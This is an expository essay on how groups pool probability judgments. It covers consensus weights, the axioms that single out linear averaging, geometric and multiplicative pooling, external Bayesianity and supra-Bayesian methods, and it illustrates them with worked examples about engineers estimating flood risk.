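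So a lot depends on where the respect weights come from. According to Martini, the 1981 book discusses four cases, including a census and the estimation of a quantity with as little variance as possible. As a simple example of the latter, suppose two unbiased tide gauges make independent errors with variances of 1 and 4. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, 0.8 and 0.2, and the weighted average has a variance of 0.8, lower than that of either gauge.

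The other two cases concern forecasters. When they have a track record, each forecaster's score can be the average squared difference between her past probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 0.8 to an event that happened and 0.4 to one that didn't scores (0.04 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.1. When there is no track record, Lehrer and Wagner accept that choosing the weights becomes subjective.

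Repeated averaging matters only in that last case. If Ada, Ben and Cleo all calculated their weights from the same published record with the same formula, their rows in W would be identical, and they would agree after one round. They need further rounds only because they judge one another differently.

### Weights that change

In the elementary model, Ada uses the same three weights in every round. Wagner developed an extended model in which the members can choose new weights each time. If W₁ is the table of weights for the first round, W₂ for the second and so on, the opinions after k rounds are

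Wₖ ... W₂W₁p,

with the newest table on the left, because each table acts on the opinions that the previous rounds produced.

One reason for allowing this is that discussion may change how members see one another. Another, which Bradley mentions, is that someone may be a poor judge of tomorrow's weather but an excellent judge of who is good at forecasting it. The first table can then contain the members' respect for one another as forecasters, and the second their respect for one another as judges of forecasters. A third could cover skill at judging those judges. Keeping W fixed amounts to assuming that each person is equally good at all of these.

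Suppose the engineers keep their weights for the first round but all consider Cleo by far the best judge of colleagues. In the second round each of them gives 0.1 to Ada, 0.1 to Ben and 0.8 to Cleo. The opinions after round one were 0.41, 0.50 and 0.65, so everyone moves to 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.611, a consensus after two rounds. If they used the two tables in the opposite order, they would all move to 0.71 in the first round and stay there, but that would wrongly treat Cleo's skill at judging engineers as skill at judging sea walls.

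Changing weights make convergence harder to guarantee. Suppose two people start at 0.2 and 0.8, and each gives the other a weight of 1/4 in the first round, 1/16 in the second, 1/64 in the third and so on. Every weight is positive, but the gap between them is multiplied by 1/2, then 7/8, then 31/32 and so on, and the product of these factors is about 0.42. They end up near 0.37 and 0.63 and never agree. This can't happen if all the weights stay above some fixed minimum. If three people always gave one another, and themselves, at least 0.05, each round would shrink the widest gap to at most 85% of its size, however much the weights changed otherwise.

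### Budgets and utilities

The algorithm also applies to numbers that are not probabilities. Wagner's 1978 paper begins with groups that need to agree on any set of numbers, and his first example is dividing funds among competing projects. Wagner (2009), in *Allocation Aggregation for a Finite Valuation Domain*, calls this an allocation problem, one in which the values must sum to a fixed positive total. Assigning probabilities to a set of possible worlds is the special case in which the total is one.

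Suppose the town has 10 million to spend, and the three engineers apply the same consensual weights as before.

| | Sea wall | Moving houses | Warning system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Cleo | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Consensus | 3.52 | 3.62 | 2.86 | 10 |

The consensus budget adds up to exactly 10 million, because averaging budgets with the same total preserves that total. Other ways of finding a middle value often do not. For example, the medians of the three columns are 3, 3 and 2, which would leave 2 million unspent. Wagner (2014), in *Arithmetic Probability Pooling*, counts preserving the total among the "charms" of arithmetic averaging.

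The engineers might want different weights for this question, since Ben's colleagues may trust him on storms but not on the cost of moving houses. But within one budget, they have to apply the same weights to every column. If they gave Ada all the weight for the sea wall, Ben all of it for moving houses and Cleo all of it for the warning system, they would spend 8 + 5 + 6 = 19 million.

Wagner also intended the method for the utilities that a group uses to calculate expected utility. The members would then not need to share a utility function from the outset, as Stone assumed, because they could reach one by averaging. But utilities have no common scale, unlike probabilities and sums of money, and Sen faced the same difficulty when he rebuilt Arrow's framework. The engineers would have to agree on what a unit of utility means for each of them before the first round, and respect weights can't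 settle that.

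## The axioms that single out weighted averaging

Besides the argument from respect, a theorem also supports averaging. Janos Aczél and Carl Wagner published it in 1980, and Kevin McConway published a related form in 1981. It shows that linear pooling is the only method that satisfies two conditions, neither of which refers to averages.

Suppose Ada and Ben distinguish three possible worlds for the coming winter: no flood, a minor flood and a major flood. Eventwise independence requires the collective probability of an event to depend only on the individual probabilities of that event. The panel's probability for a major flood may therefore depend on the probabilities Ada and Ben give to a major flood, but not on how they divide the remaining probability between a minor flood and none. Zero preservation requires the panel to give an event probability zero if every member does.

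If there are at least three worlds, and the method has to work for every combination of opinions that members might hold, the only methods that satisfy these two conditions are weighted averages with the same weights for every event. This rules out, for example, taking the highest opinion about a major flood, the median opinion about a minor one and some other formula for no flood, which eventwise independence alone seems to allow.

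Unanimity preservation can replace zero preservation. If all members share an opinion that gives an event probability zero, the group must adopt that opinion and so give the event zero too. By eventwise independence, the group must then give the event zero whenever every member does, even if they disagree about everything else. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves both versions for densities like those in Stone's original rule.

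### The proof

Wagner gives a proof that needs little more than school algebra. Its main step moves probability from one world to another.

| | Minor flood | Major flood | No flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, before | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Ben, before | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ada, after | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Ben, after | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Neither of them has changed their mind about "no flood", so by eventwise independence the panel's probability for it stays the same. The panel's three probabilities sum to one, so the total for the two kinds of flood also stays the same. After the change, the whole of that total belongs to the major flood, because zero preservation gives the minor flood nothing. If F_minor and F_major are the panel's formulas for the two events, then

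F_major(0.3, 0.7) = F_minor(0.2, 0.3) + F_major(0.1, 0.4).

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let x be the list of the members' probabilities for a minor flood and y the list for a major one. As long as no member's two probabilities add up to more than 1,

F_major(x + y) = F_minor(x) + F_major(y).

Now let everyone give the major flood probability zero, so that y is a list of zeros. Then F_major(y) is zero, and the equation becomes F_major(x) = F_minor(x). The two formulas are therefore the same. In a larger problem the argument applies to any two worlds, with "one of the other worlds" in the place of "no flood", so a single function F serves for all of them and satisfies

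F(x + y) = F(x) + F(y).

This is Cauchy's equation, and it lets us split the panel's probability into a contribution from each member. For example, F(0.2, 0.3) = F(0.2, 0) + F(0, 0.3). We write f(x) for Ada's contribution F(x, 0), and w for f(1). Cauchy's equation also holds for f, so adding f(0.1) ten times gives f(1). Hence f(0.1) = 0.1w, f(0.3) = 0.3w, and in the same way f(x) = wx for every fraction x.

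That leaves irrational numbers such as 1/√2. If x is less than y, then f(y) − f(x) = f(y − x), which is a probability and so can't be negative. This means f never decreases as x grows, so f(1/√2) lies between the values of f at any fraction below 1/√2 and any fraction above it. Those values are w times the fractions, and we can choose fractions as close to 1/√2 as we like, so f(1/√2) must be w/√2.

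Ben's contribution is likewise some number v times his probability, so the panel's probability for each world is w times Ada's plus v times Ben's. If both are certain of a major flood, the panel gives the other two worlds probability 0 and the major flood probability 1, so w + v = 1. The same argument works for larger panels, with one term for each member. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds it contains, so the same weights apply to events.

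The proof also shows that Ada's weight, w = F(1, 0), is the probability that the panel would give to something Ada was certain of and Ben had ruled out.

### Two worlds, or no zero preservation

The main step needs a third world whose probability stays fixed while the other two change. If the only worlds are "flood" and "no flood", methods other than linear pooling also satisfy both conditions. One is to take the median of three members' opinions. If they give a flood probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the medians are 0.2 for a flood and 0.8 for no flood. The two medians sum to one whatever the three opinions are.

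Geometric pooling also qualifies. With two equally weighted members, it takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each world, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose Ada gives a flood probability 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.5. The square roots are √0.05 for a flood and √0.45 for no flood, or about 0.224 and 0.671. The second is three times the first, so the pooled probability of a flood is 0.25, whereas the plain average is 0.3. The calculation also uses each member's probability of no flood, but this is 1 minus their probability of a flood, so the method still satisfies eventwise independence. If one member is certain of a flood and the other is certain there will be none, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so the panel needs a special convention for that case, such as answering 0.5.

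Without zero preservation, eventwise independence still forces a formula close to an average when there are at least three worlds. Wagner explains that he, Aczél and Ng showed this in 1984. The panel may now mix a fixed opinion with those of its members. For example, it could give a weight of 0.2 to the town's flood records and share the remaining 0.8 among the engineers. It could even ignore the engineers and always report the records.

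With a finite number of worlds, some weights can also be negative. In Wagner's example, the group subtracts one member's probability for each world from 1 and divides by the number of worlds minus one. If that member gives three worlds 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the group gives them 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. These sum to one, but the group's probability for a world falls as the member's rises. Requiring that higher individual probabilities never lower the collective one excludes negative weights, but it still permits the fixed opinion.

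### Weights for different subjects

A panel might want to give Ada more weight on minor floods, which she studies, and Ben more weight on major ones. The theorem excludes this, for the same reason the engineers could not choose separate weights for each column of their budget. Suppose Ada is certain of a minor flood and Ben of a major one. The panel's probability for a minor flood is then Ada's weight on minor floods, and its probability for a major flood is Ben's weight on major floods. If both weights are 0.8, the probabilities sum to 1.6. They must sum to 1, so Ben's weight on major floods must be 1 minus Ada's weight on minor ones. It is also 1 minus her weight on major ones, so Ada must have the same weight on both.

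The panel could divide both probabilities by 1.6 to get 0.5 each. But the divisor depends on everyone's opinions about all the worlds, so rescaling breaks eventwise independence. A group that wants to give specialists more weight on their own subjects has to give up the axiom, and Dietrich and List accept that such weights would otherwise be plausible.

### Changing the agenda

The main practical argument for eventwise independence is that it prevents whoever chooses the events under discussion from using that choice to change the group's probability for an event. Suppose Ada gives a major flood probability 0.1, Ben gives it 0.5, and the panel uses geometric pooling. If the chair asks only whether there will be a major flood, the pooled probability is 0.25, as in the two-world calculation. If the chair also asks them to distinguish a minor flood from no flood, Ada gives 0.8 to a minor flood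 and 0.1 to none, and Ben gives 0.1 and 0.4. The square roots of the products of their probabilities for major, minor and none are about 0.224, 0.283 and 0.2, and rescaling them gives a major flood probability 0.32. If the town builds a barrier whenever that probability exceeds 0.3, the chair's extra question causes the barrier to be built. The linear pool gives a major flood probability 0.3 in both cases.

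McConway proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to requiring that a group get the same result whether it merges worlds before or after pooling. Statisticians call this removal of detail from an opinion "marginalization". Here it means merging "minor flood" and "no flood" into "no major flood".

Dietrich and List add that eventwise independence lets a group divide up its work. On one day, their climate panel could settle the probability that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed the threshold, and on another it could consider the Arctic ice without reopening the first result. The panel would still have to use the same weights on both days. They also connect the axiom with the democratic idea that a group's view on an issue should depend only on its members' views on that issue.

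Eventwise independence protects the group against the chair, but members can still move a linear pool by misreporting their opinions. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) considers methods for pooling opinions about a quantity, such as the height of a tide, and proves that the only eventwise independent ones that resist strategic misreporting, in the paper's sense, are dictatorial. Any panel that gives weight to at least two members therefore has to rely partly on their honesty.

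### Composite events

Eventwise independence is most plausible for events that people have views about, but the axiom applies to every set of worlds. Dietrich and List give "snow or wind" as an example of an artificial event, and see no reason why its collective probability should depend only on the probabilities that individuals assign to it.

Suppose a mountain road closes if there is snow or high wind, and the panel trusts Ada on snow and Ben on wind. On Monday, both give snow probability 0.5 and wind zero. On Tuesday, Ada's probabilities stay the same, but Ben gives wind 0.5 and snow zero. Each of them gives "snow or wind" a probability of 0.5 on both days, so eventwise independence requires the panel to give it the same probability on both days. But on Tuesday each specialist reports a danger in their own field. If the panel follows them and treats snow and wind as independent, the probability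 of snow or wind is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

A supporter of linear pooling can't simply exempt composite events from the axiom, because the proof uses them. If the panel's questions are whether it will snow and whether it will be windy, each world is a combination, such as snow without wind. Without these combinations, the panel would have only two yes-or-no questions, and it could use a different formula for each, because any two numbers from 0 to 1 can be the probabilities of snow and wind. The objection is weaker when the worlds are ranges of a single quantity, such as the height of a flood, since people can judge each range directly.

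Dietrich and List (2013) develop a "premise-based" method that pools the opinions about basic events first and then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of events derived from them. If the panel settles on 0.5 for snow and 0.3 for wind, the probability of "snow or wind" must lie between 0.5, when it is windy only if it snows, and 0.8, when the two never happen together. The panel must choose a value in that range on other grounds, such as what its members know about how storms form. Although this method relaxes the axiom, it still leads to linear pooling (weighted averaging) of the basic events under some of the assumptions that Dietrich and List consider.

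### Losing an agreed independence

Two events are independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose two engineers agree that a failure of the sea wall (A) and a failure of the pumps (B) are independent. One gives each failure a probability of 0.2, and the other gives each 0.8. Their probabilities for a double failure are 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

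With equal weights, the pool assigns A and B probability 0.5 each and the double failure (0.04 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.34, rather than the 0.25 that independence would require. In the pooled opinion, a failure of the wall raises the probability that the pumps fail from 0.5 to 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68, although both engineers consider the two failures independent.

For two members with weights w and 1 − w who both treat A and B as independent, the difference between the pooled joint probability and the product of the pooled separate probabilities is

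w(1 − w)(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are their probabilities for A, and b₁ and b₂ those for B. In the example it is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The difference disappears only if the members agree about the probability of A or of B, or if one of them has all the weight. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, have a milder case in which one person gives both events 0.5 and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.6. The formula gives a difference of only 0.0075.

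The figure of 0.34 would make sense for someone who thought that exactly one of the engineers was right and that each was equally likely to be. A broken wall would then be evidence that the pessimist was right, and so a reason to worry about the pumps. The figure is harder to justify for a panel that has adopted 0.5 as its estimate for each failure and accepts its members' reasons for treating the two failures as unconnected.

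According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), Laddaga pointed out this failure of linear pooling in 1977, as did Lehrer and Wagner in their 1983 reply to him. The only eventwise independent methods that avoid it give one person all the power. Wagner proved a result of this kind in 1984, and Koliander and colleagues prove for densities that only dictatorial rules are eventwise independent and preserve all agreed independence.

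Geometric pooling, unlike weighted averaging, keeps the two failures independent in this example. The optimist gives the four worlds (both fail, only the wall fails, only the pumps fail, neither fails) probabilities of 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.64, and the pessimist gives them the same numbers in reverse. For each world, the square root of the product of the two probabilities is 0.16, so after rescaling each world has probability 0.25. Pennock and Wellman note that geometric pooling always preserves the independence of two events when they are the only events under consideration.

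But this advantage can disappear when the panel considers a third event. Suppose both engineers give each failure a probability of 0.5 and treat the failures as independent. Each engineer therefore gives 0.25 to each of the four combinations of the wall and the pumps failing or holding. They also agree about the chance that the hospital will flood, except after a double failure, where one says 0.9 and the other 0.1. Geometric pooling leaves the three combinations on which they agree at 0.25 before rescaling, but cuts the double failure to 0.25 × (√0.09 + √0.09) = 0.15. After rescaling, the double failure has probability 0.167 and each other combination 0.278. The wall and the pumps each now fail with probability 0.444, so independence would require a double failure to have probability 0.198, not 0.167. The engineers' disagreement about the hospital has changed the pooled probabilities for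 the wall and the pumps, on which they agreed, and made the two failures dependent. Linear pooling would have kept each failure at 0.5 and the double failure at 0.25.

Christian Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that this problem extends beyond linear pooling. If there are at least five worlds, and the collective probability of each is proportional to some function of the probabilities that individuals assign to it, then only a dictatorial rule preserves every independence on which the members agree. According to Dietrich and List, all non-dictatorial linear, geometric and multiplicative rules fail to do so. The loss of independence is therefore a weak reason to prefer geometric or multiplicative pooling to linear pooling, although geometric pooling preserves some kinds of independence that linear pooling loses.

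It is also doubtful whether a group should preserve every independence, though Wagner (2011) observes in *Peer Disagreement and Independence Preservation* that people have often recommended it. Some cases of independence are numerical accidents. With a fair die, "even" and "at most four" are independent because 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, but this doesn't reflect a lack of causal connection, and a slight bias in the die would usually destroy it. Dietrich and List think it more reasonable to preserve only the independence that comes from the causal structure of the situation. If the wall and the pumps have no common cause of failure, the panel could pool the probability of each failure separately and multiply the results, which gives 0.25. This would treat the double failure as a derived event and give up eventwise independence for it.

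### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem determines the form of the pooling rule but not the size of the weights. Equal weights satisfy its conditions, and so do weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or of 1 and 0, which make one member a dictator. Dietrich and List show that the same kinds of axioms allow only dictatorships when a group combines preferences, but allow any weighted average when it combines probabilities. To get equal weights, the group needs a further condition, such as that swapping two members' opinions never changes the result.

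The weights also can't depend on members' reported opinions. A panel that cuts the weight of whoever is furthest from the rest is not using linear pooling, even though it calculates an average each time. Lehrer and Wagner's consensual weights meet the requirement if members assign respect without regard to one another's probabilities. If Ada lowers Cleo's weight because Cleo's 0.8 strikes her as absurd, the theorem no longer supports the result.

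## The case for multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them

The axioms behind linear pooling apply to a group's opinions at a single moment. They do not cover how the group should respond to new evidence, and Bayesian critics think averaging goes wrong there.

A Bayesian revises an opinion by multiplying the probability of each world by the likelihood of the evidence, which is how probable the evidence would be if that world were actual. She then rescales the results to sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, odds are easier to use. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. If evidence is four times as likely when the event happens as when it doesn't, it multiplies anyone's odds by four.

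Suppose Ada thinks the probability that the sea wall will fail this winter is 0.2, and Ben thinks it is 0.8. A diver then reports a crack, and both agree that such a report is four times as likely if the wall will fail as if it won't. Ada's odds rise from 1/4 to 1, so her probability becomes 0.5. Ben's odds rise from 4 to 16, so his becomes about 0.94. The average of their new probabilities is 0.72. But if they had averaged before the report, they would have started from 0.5, and the report would have raised that to 0.8.

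If the town replaces the wall whenever the probability exceeds 0.75, whoever holds the diver's report can decide the matter by choosing whether to release it before or after the engineers pool their opinions. Dietrich and List point out that this person may only want to improve the group's opinion, but the group would still have to work out which of the two results is better. Elkin and Pettigrew give a legal version of the problem. Suppose a company's board is liable for an injury if it, as a group, thought the injury sufficiently probable. With linear pooling, the verdict could depend on whether the court pools the directors' opinions before or after taking their shared evidence into account.

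In 1964 Madansky proposed a requirement called external Bayesianity. Updating everyone's opinions on shared evidence and then pooling them must give the same result as pooling first and then updating the collective opinion.

### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling meets this requirement. If the members have weights w₁, ..., wₙ that are non-negative and sum to one, the collective probability of each world ω is

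P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × ... × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ,

where c is whatever number makes the collective probabilities sum to one. For a yes-or-no question, this amounts to taking a weighted geometric average of the members' odds. With equal weights, Ada's and Ben's original odds of 1/4 and 4 average to 1, and the diver's report raises this to 4, a probability of 0.8. If they update first, their odds are 1 and 16, and the geometric average is again 4.

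The proof for any number of worlds takes a few lines. Let L(ω) be the likelihood of the shared evidence in world ω. After updating, member i's probability for ω is proportional to Pᵢ(ω)L(ω). Pooling the updated opinions therefore gives something proportional to

[P₁(ω)L(ω)]^w₁ × ... × [Pₙ(ω)L(ω)]^wₙ = P₁(ω)^w₁ × ... × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ × L(ω)^(w₁ + ... + wₙ).

The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L(ω). Pooling first and then updating gives the same product. Two probability assignments proportional to the same product must be equal, because both sum to one.

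The result is easier to understand in log odds. Evidence adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, and geometric pooling averages log odds, so it adds that amount to the average too. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* accordingly describes the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' Bayesian evidence.

The proof fails if the weights don't sum to one. If the engineers multiplied their probabilities, giving each a weight of 1, the diver's report would count twice when they updated before pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew nevertheless classify all such products as externally Bayesian, because they consider only evidence that some event has definitely occurred. The likelihood of that evidence is 1 in the worlds where the event occurs and 0 in the others, so squaring it changes nothing.

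Linear pooling almost never passes the test. Elkin and Pettigrew describe a theorem of Madansky's for a group of two members who learn evidence E. The order of pooling and updating makes no difference to the group's probability for an event X only if one member has all the weight, the two agree on the probability of E, or they agree on the probability of X given E. Ada and Ben meet none of these conditions.

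Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, showed that geometric pooling is the only externally Bayesian formula under certain regularity conditions. Without those conditions, other formulas also qualify, and Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) describe them in full in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. Some of these formulas let the weights depend on the members' opinions, provided that the weights don't change when all members update on the same evidence. Dietrich and List think the extra axioms that exclude such formulas are technical and not compelling in their own right, so geometric pooling still lacks an axiomatic justification as neat as the one for linear pooling.

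### One member's zero

Because a product is zero if any of its factors is zero, geometric pooling assigns probability zero to a world whenever a member with any weight does, whatever the others think. Suppose ten members assign a probability of 0.5 to a flood and an eleventh assigns 0. With equal weights, the linear pool gives a probability of about 0.45 and the geometric pool gives 0.

Dietrich and List avoid the problem by allowing only opinions that give every world a positive probability, which also keeps the formula from dividing zero by zero. But a very small probability can have nearly the same effect as zero. If the eleventh member says one in a million instead of zero, the pooled probability is 0.22, and if she says one in a trillion, it is 0.075.

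Whether the veto is a fault depends on where the zero came from. If the eleventh member has just seen that a new floodgate makes a flood impossible, the others ought to follow her, and a linear pool would wrongly leave them at 0.45. If she is just careless, her zero overrides whatever the other ten know. Later evidence can't correct this, because updating multiplies the group's probability by a likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero.

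### Shared and private evidence

Both engineers heard the diver's report. Dietrich and List argue that geometric pooling suits groups whose members all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, as they might after a long discussion. It doesn't suit a group whose members have each learned something the others don't know.

Suppose separate evidence has led each expert on a climate panel to raise their probability that greenhouse gas concentrations exceed a critical threshold from a much lower value to 0.9. Someone who had seen all the evidence would be more confident than any of them, so the panel's probability should be above 0.9. For the same reason, if separate evidence had lowered every expert's probability to 0.1, the panel's should be below 0.1.

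Unanimity preservation therefore fails, even though it looks like the least controversial axiom. Replacing it with zero preservation doesn't solve the problem, because zero preservation and eventwise independence together still lead to averaging, and every average of 0.9 and 0.9 is 0.9. Anyone who thinks the panel's probability should be higher than 0.9 has to reject eventwise independence.

Giving more weight to members who have more private evidence would not account for that evidence in the panel's case, because no choice of weights changes the result. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, also object that weights distinguish between experts only "in vague, somewhat ill defined ways".

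The group's probability should also depend on where its members started, not just on their current probabilities. *Bayesian Group Belief* (Dietrich 2010) considers a group whose members all give a hypothesis 0.7. If they started from 0.5, each has found evidence for it, and the group should end up above 0.7. If they started from 0.9, each has found evidence against it, and the group should end up below 0.7. If they started from 0.7, their evidence was neutral, and the group should stay at 0.7.

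External Bayesianity becomes less attractive too. Suppose Ada and Ben had each received a different diver's report, each four times as likely if the wall was going to fail as if it was not. Their individual opinions would have risen to 0.5 and 0.94, as before, and geometric pooling would again have given 0.8. But the group would now have two reports, which should multiply its odds by 16 and raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.94.

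### Multiplicative pooling

Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling for groups whose members have separate evidence. The collective probability of each world is

P(ω) = c × P₀(ω) × P₁(ω) × ... × Pₙ(ω),

where c again rescales the results and P₀ is a fixed probability assignment called the calibrating probability. The members have no weights.

Multiplicative pooling is derived from an axiom called individualwise Bayesianity. Suppose Ada alone learns something. The axiom requires the collective opinion to be the same whether she updates her opinion before the group pools or the group pools first and then updates the collective opinion on her information. Multiplicative pooling satisfies this because the likelihood of Ada's evidence enters the product exactly once in either case.

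Dietrich and List also prove that no other rule satisfies the axiom if all opinions give every world a positive probability. The argument starts with a group whose members all hold the uniform opinion, which gives every world the same probability, and whose collective opinion is P₀. If Ada received evidence whose likelihood in each world ω was P₁(ω), her opinion would change from the uniform one to her actual one, P₁. By the axiom, the collective opinion must then change as if the group had updated on that evidence, so it becomes proportional to P₀P₁. Changing Ben's opinion from the uniform one to P₂ makes the collective opinion proportional to P₀P₁P₂, and so on through the group, until it is proportional to P₀P₁ ... Pₙ.

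The calibrating probability P₀ keeps the group from counting its members' shared prior more than once. Suppose all n members began with the same prior p, based only on the information they share. Each member's current opinion includes p, so the product of their opinions includes it n times. For the group to count p once, P₀ must be proportional to 1/pⁿ⁻¹. Dietrich and List obtain the same formula by requiring that a group whose members have no private evidence stay at p. If p is uniform, so is P₀, and the group can just multiply its members' opinions and rescale.

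For a yes-or-no question, the collective odds are the product of the n members' odds, divided by the prior odds n − 1 times. Suppose Ada and Ben both start from a probability of 0.1, the rate at which similar walls have failed in the past. Ada then studies the foundations while Ben studies the tides, and each arrives at 0.9. The prior odds are 1/9 and each engineer's final odds are 9, so the collective odds are 9 × 9 / (1/9) = 729, a probability of 0.9986. Each study multiplied the odds by 81, so applying both to the prior odds also gives 1/9 × 81 × 81 = 729.

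Dietrich's calculations for groups of two show how much the prior matters.

| Members' opinions | Group, prior 0.1 | Group, prior 0.5 | Group, prior 0.9 | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In each row the group's probability falls as the prior rises, because a current opinion of 0.9 reflects strong evidence if the person started from 0.1 but no net evidence if she started from 0.9. The last row is perhaps the best argument against averaging. With a prior of 0.1, the member who is still at 0.1 has learned nothing either way, so the group should adopt the other member's 0.9. Averaging gives a lower probability, as if his lack of evidence counted against her opinion.

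The members also don't have to describe their evidence to one another. Dietrich gives the example of a juror who has noticed the defendant's suspicious smile, which the other jurors might not have recognised as suspicious. She may be unable to convey exactly what she saw, but she can report her probability of guilt before and after seeing it, which is all the other jurors need.

If the members have different priors, Dietrich's formula multiplies a collective prior by the ratio of each member's current opinion to that member's own prior. Suppose Ada moved from 0.2 to 0.5 and Ben from 0.5 to 0.8, so each found evidence that multiplied the odds by 4. The group still has to choose a collective prior, and since the two priors rest on shared information, geometric pooling is a reasonable way to combine them. Their prior odds of 1/4 and 1 have a geometric average of 1/2. Multiplying this by 4 once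 for each engineer's evidence gives odds of 8, or a probability of 0.89, which is higher than either engineer's current opinion. Dietrich proves that the whole procedure is externally Bayesian exactly when the rule for combining the priors is.

All of this assumes that the members' evidence is independent given whether the wall will fail. If Ada and Ben both got to 0.9 by reading the same survey, the group's probability should be 0.9, not 0.9986. If members share only some of their evidence, the group needs a more complicated formula and has to know who shares what.

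### Treating opinions as data

In another approach, which statisticians call supra-Bayesian pooling, the decision maker treats each expert's stated probability as data and updates her own opinion on it, rather than looking for a general pooling formula. Morris introduced the approach in 1974. Others developed it, including Winkler in a 1981 paper on dependent information sources and Lindley in a 1983 paper on reconciling probability distributions.

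Suppose the mayor thinks the probability of a flood this winter is 0.3, and Ada tells her it is 0.8. The mayor asks how often Ada says 0.8 before winters with a flood and how often before winters without one. If Ada says it before 40% of the winters with a flood and 20% of those without, her statement is twice as likely when a flood is coming. The mayor therefore multiplies her odds by two instead of averaging 0.3 and 0.8. This raises her odds from 3/7 to 6/7 and her probability to 0.46. She has discounted Ada's 0.8 heavily, because Ada often says 0.8 when no flood follows. If Ada said 0.8 more often before winters without a flood than before winters with one, her statement would lower the mayor's probability.

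Now suppose Ben also says 0.8 and has the same record as Ada. If their judgements are independent, given whether a flood is coming, his statement doubles the mayor's odds again and raises her probability to 0.63. If he always copies Ada, his statement adds no information and the mayor stays at 0.46. If their judgements are partly dependent, the mayor needs to know how often Ben says 0.8 when Ada has already said it. If he does so 70% of the time before floods and 60% of the time before dry winters, the mayor's odds rise by a factor of 7/6, which brings her probability to exactly 0.5.

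In the review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, Jacobs (1995) identifies this kind of dependence as the main difficulty in combining experts' opinions. Experts often share training, data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Jacobs shows that a group of dependent experts is worth an equal or smaller number of independent ones. Suppose ten unbiased experts estimate the height of a tide, and their errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 between any two experts. The average of their estimates is only as accurate as that of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent experts. However many such experts are added, the average is never more accurate than that of two independent experts.

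In principle, the supra-Bayesian approach can account for overconfident experts, overlapping evidence and dishonest reports, as long as the decision maker's model includes them. Multiplicative pooling gives the answer the decision maker would reach if she shared the experts' prior, accepted their readings of their own evidence and considered that evidence independent. Dietrich and List say that a thoroughgoing Bayesian might regard the supra-Bayesian approach as the only rational one.

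But the model has to be enormous. If ten experts each choose one of the eleven probabilities 0, 0.1, ..., 1, there are 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, possible combinations of answers. The decision maker needs a probability for each combination if a flood is coming, and another if it isn't. In practice she has to simplify drastically, for instance by assuming that the experts' errors follow a normal distribution with known correlations, and her conclusions then depend on how she simplifies.

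The approach also fits a mayor with advisers better than it fits a council. The mayor can use her own prior and view of the experts. Council members would first have to agree on a prior and on one another's reliability, and Dietrich observes that this might be a harder pooling problem than the original one.

### What averaging has in its favour

Defenders of linear pooling can question whether external Bayesianity is desirable. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Daniel and Fang are equally expert about horses, but Daniel thinks it very likely that a horse called Sugar won yesterday's race and Fang thinks it very unlikely. They read in the newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel made the better prediction, so it seems reasonable to give him more weight when pooling their opinions about today's race. If so, the weights should change as evidence arrives, but the argument against linear pooling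 assumed that they stay the same.

Howard Raiffa showed in 1968 how much the weights must change. A linear pool gives the same result whether the members pool or update first if each member's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability the member had given the evidence. Suppose the diver's report had a probability of 0.8 if the wall was going to fail and 0.2 if it wasn't. Ada, at 0.2, gave the report a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and Ben, at 0.8, gave it 0.68. Their old weights were equal, so their new weights are 0.32 and 0.68. The average of their updated opinions is then 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.94 = 0.80, the same as when they pool first.

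This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, and the pool is still an average at every moment. But the group has to keep track of how well each member predicted every piece of evidence. A panel that first meets after the diver's report must also decide whether equal weights are right now or would have been right before the report, which leads back to the original disagreement about order. The reply also doesn't help with private evidence, since changing the weights can't move a group above 0.9 when all its members are at 0.9.

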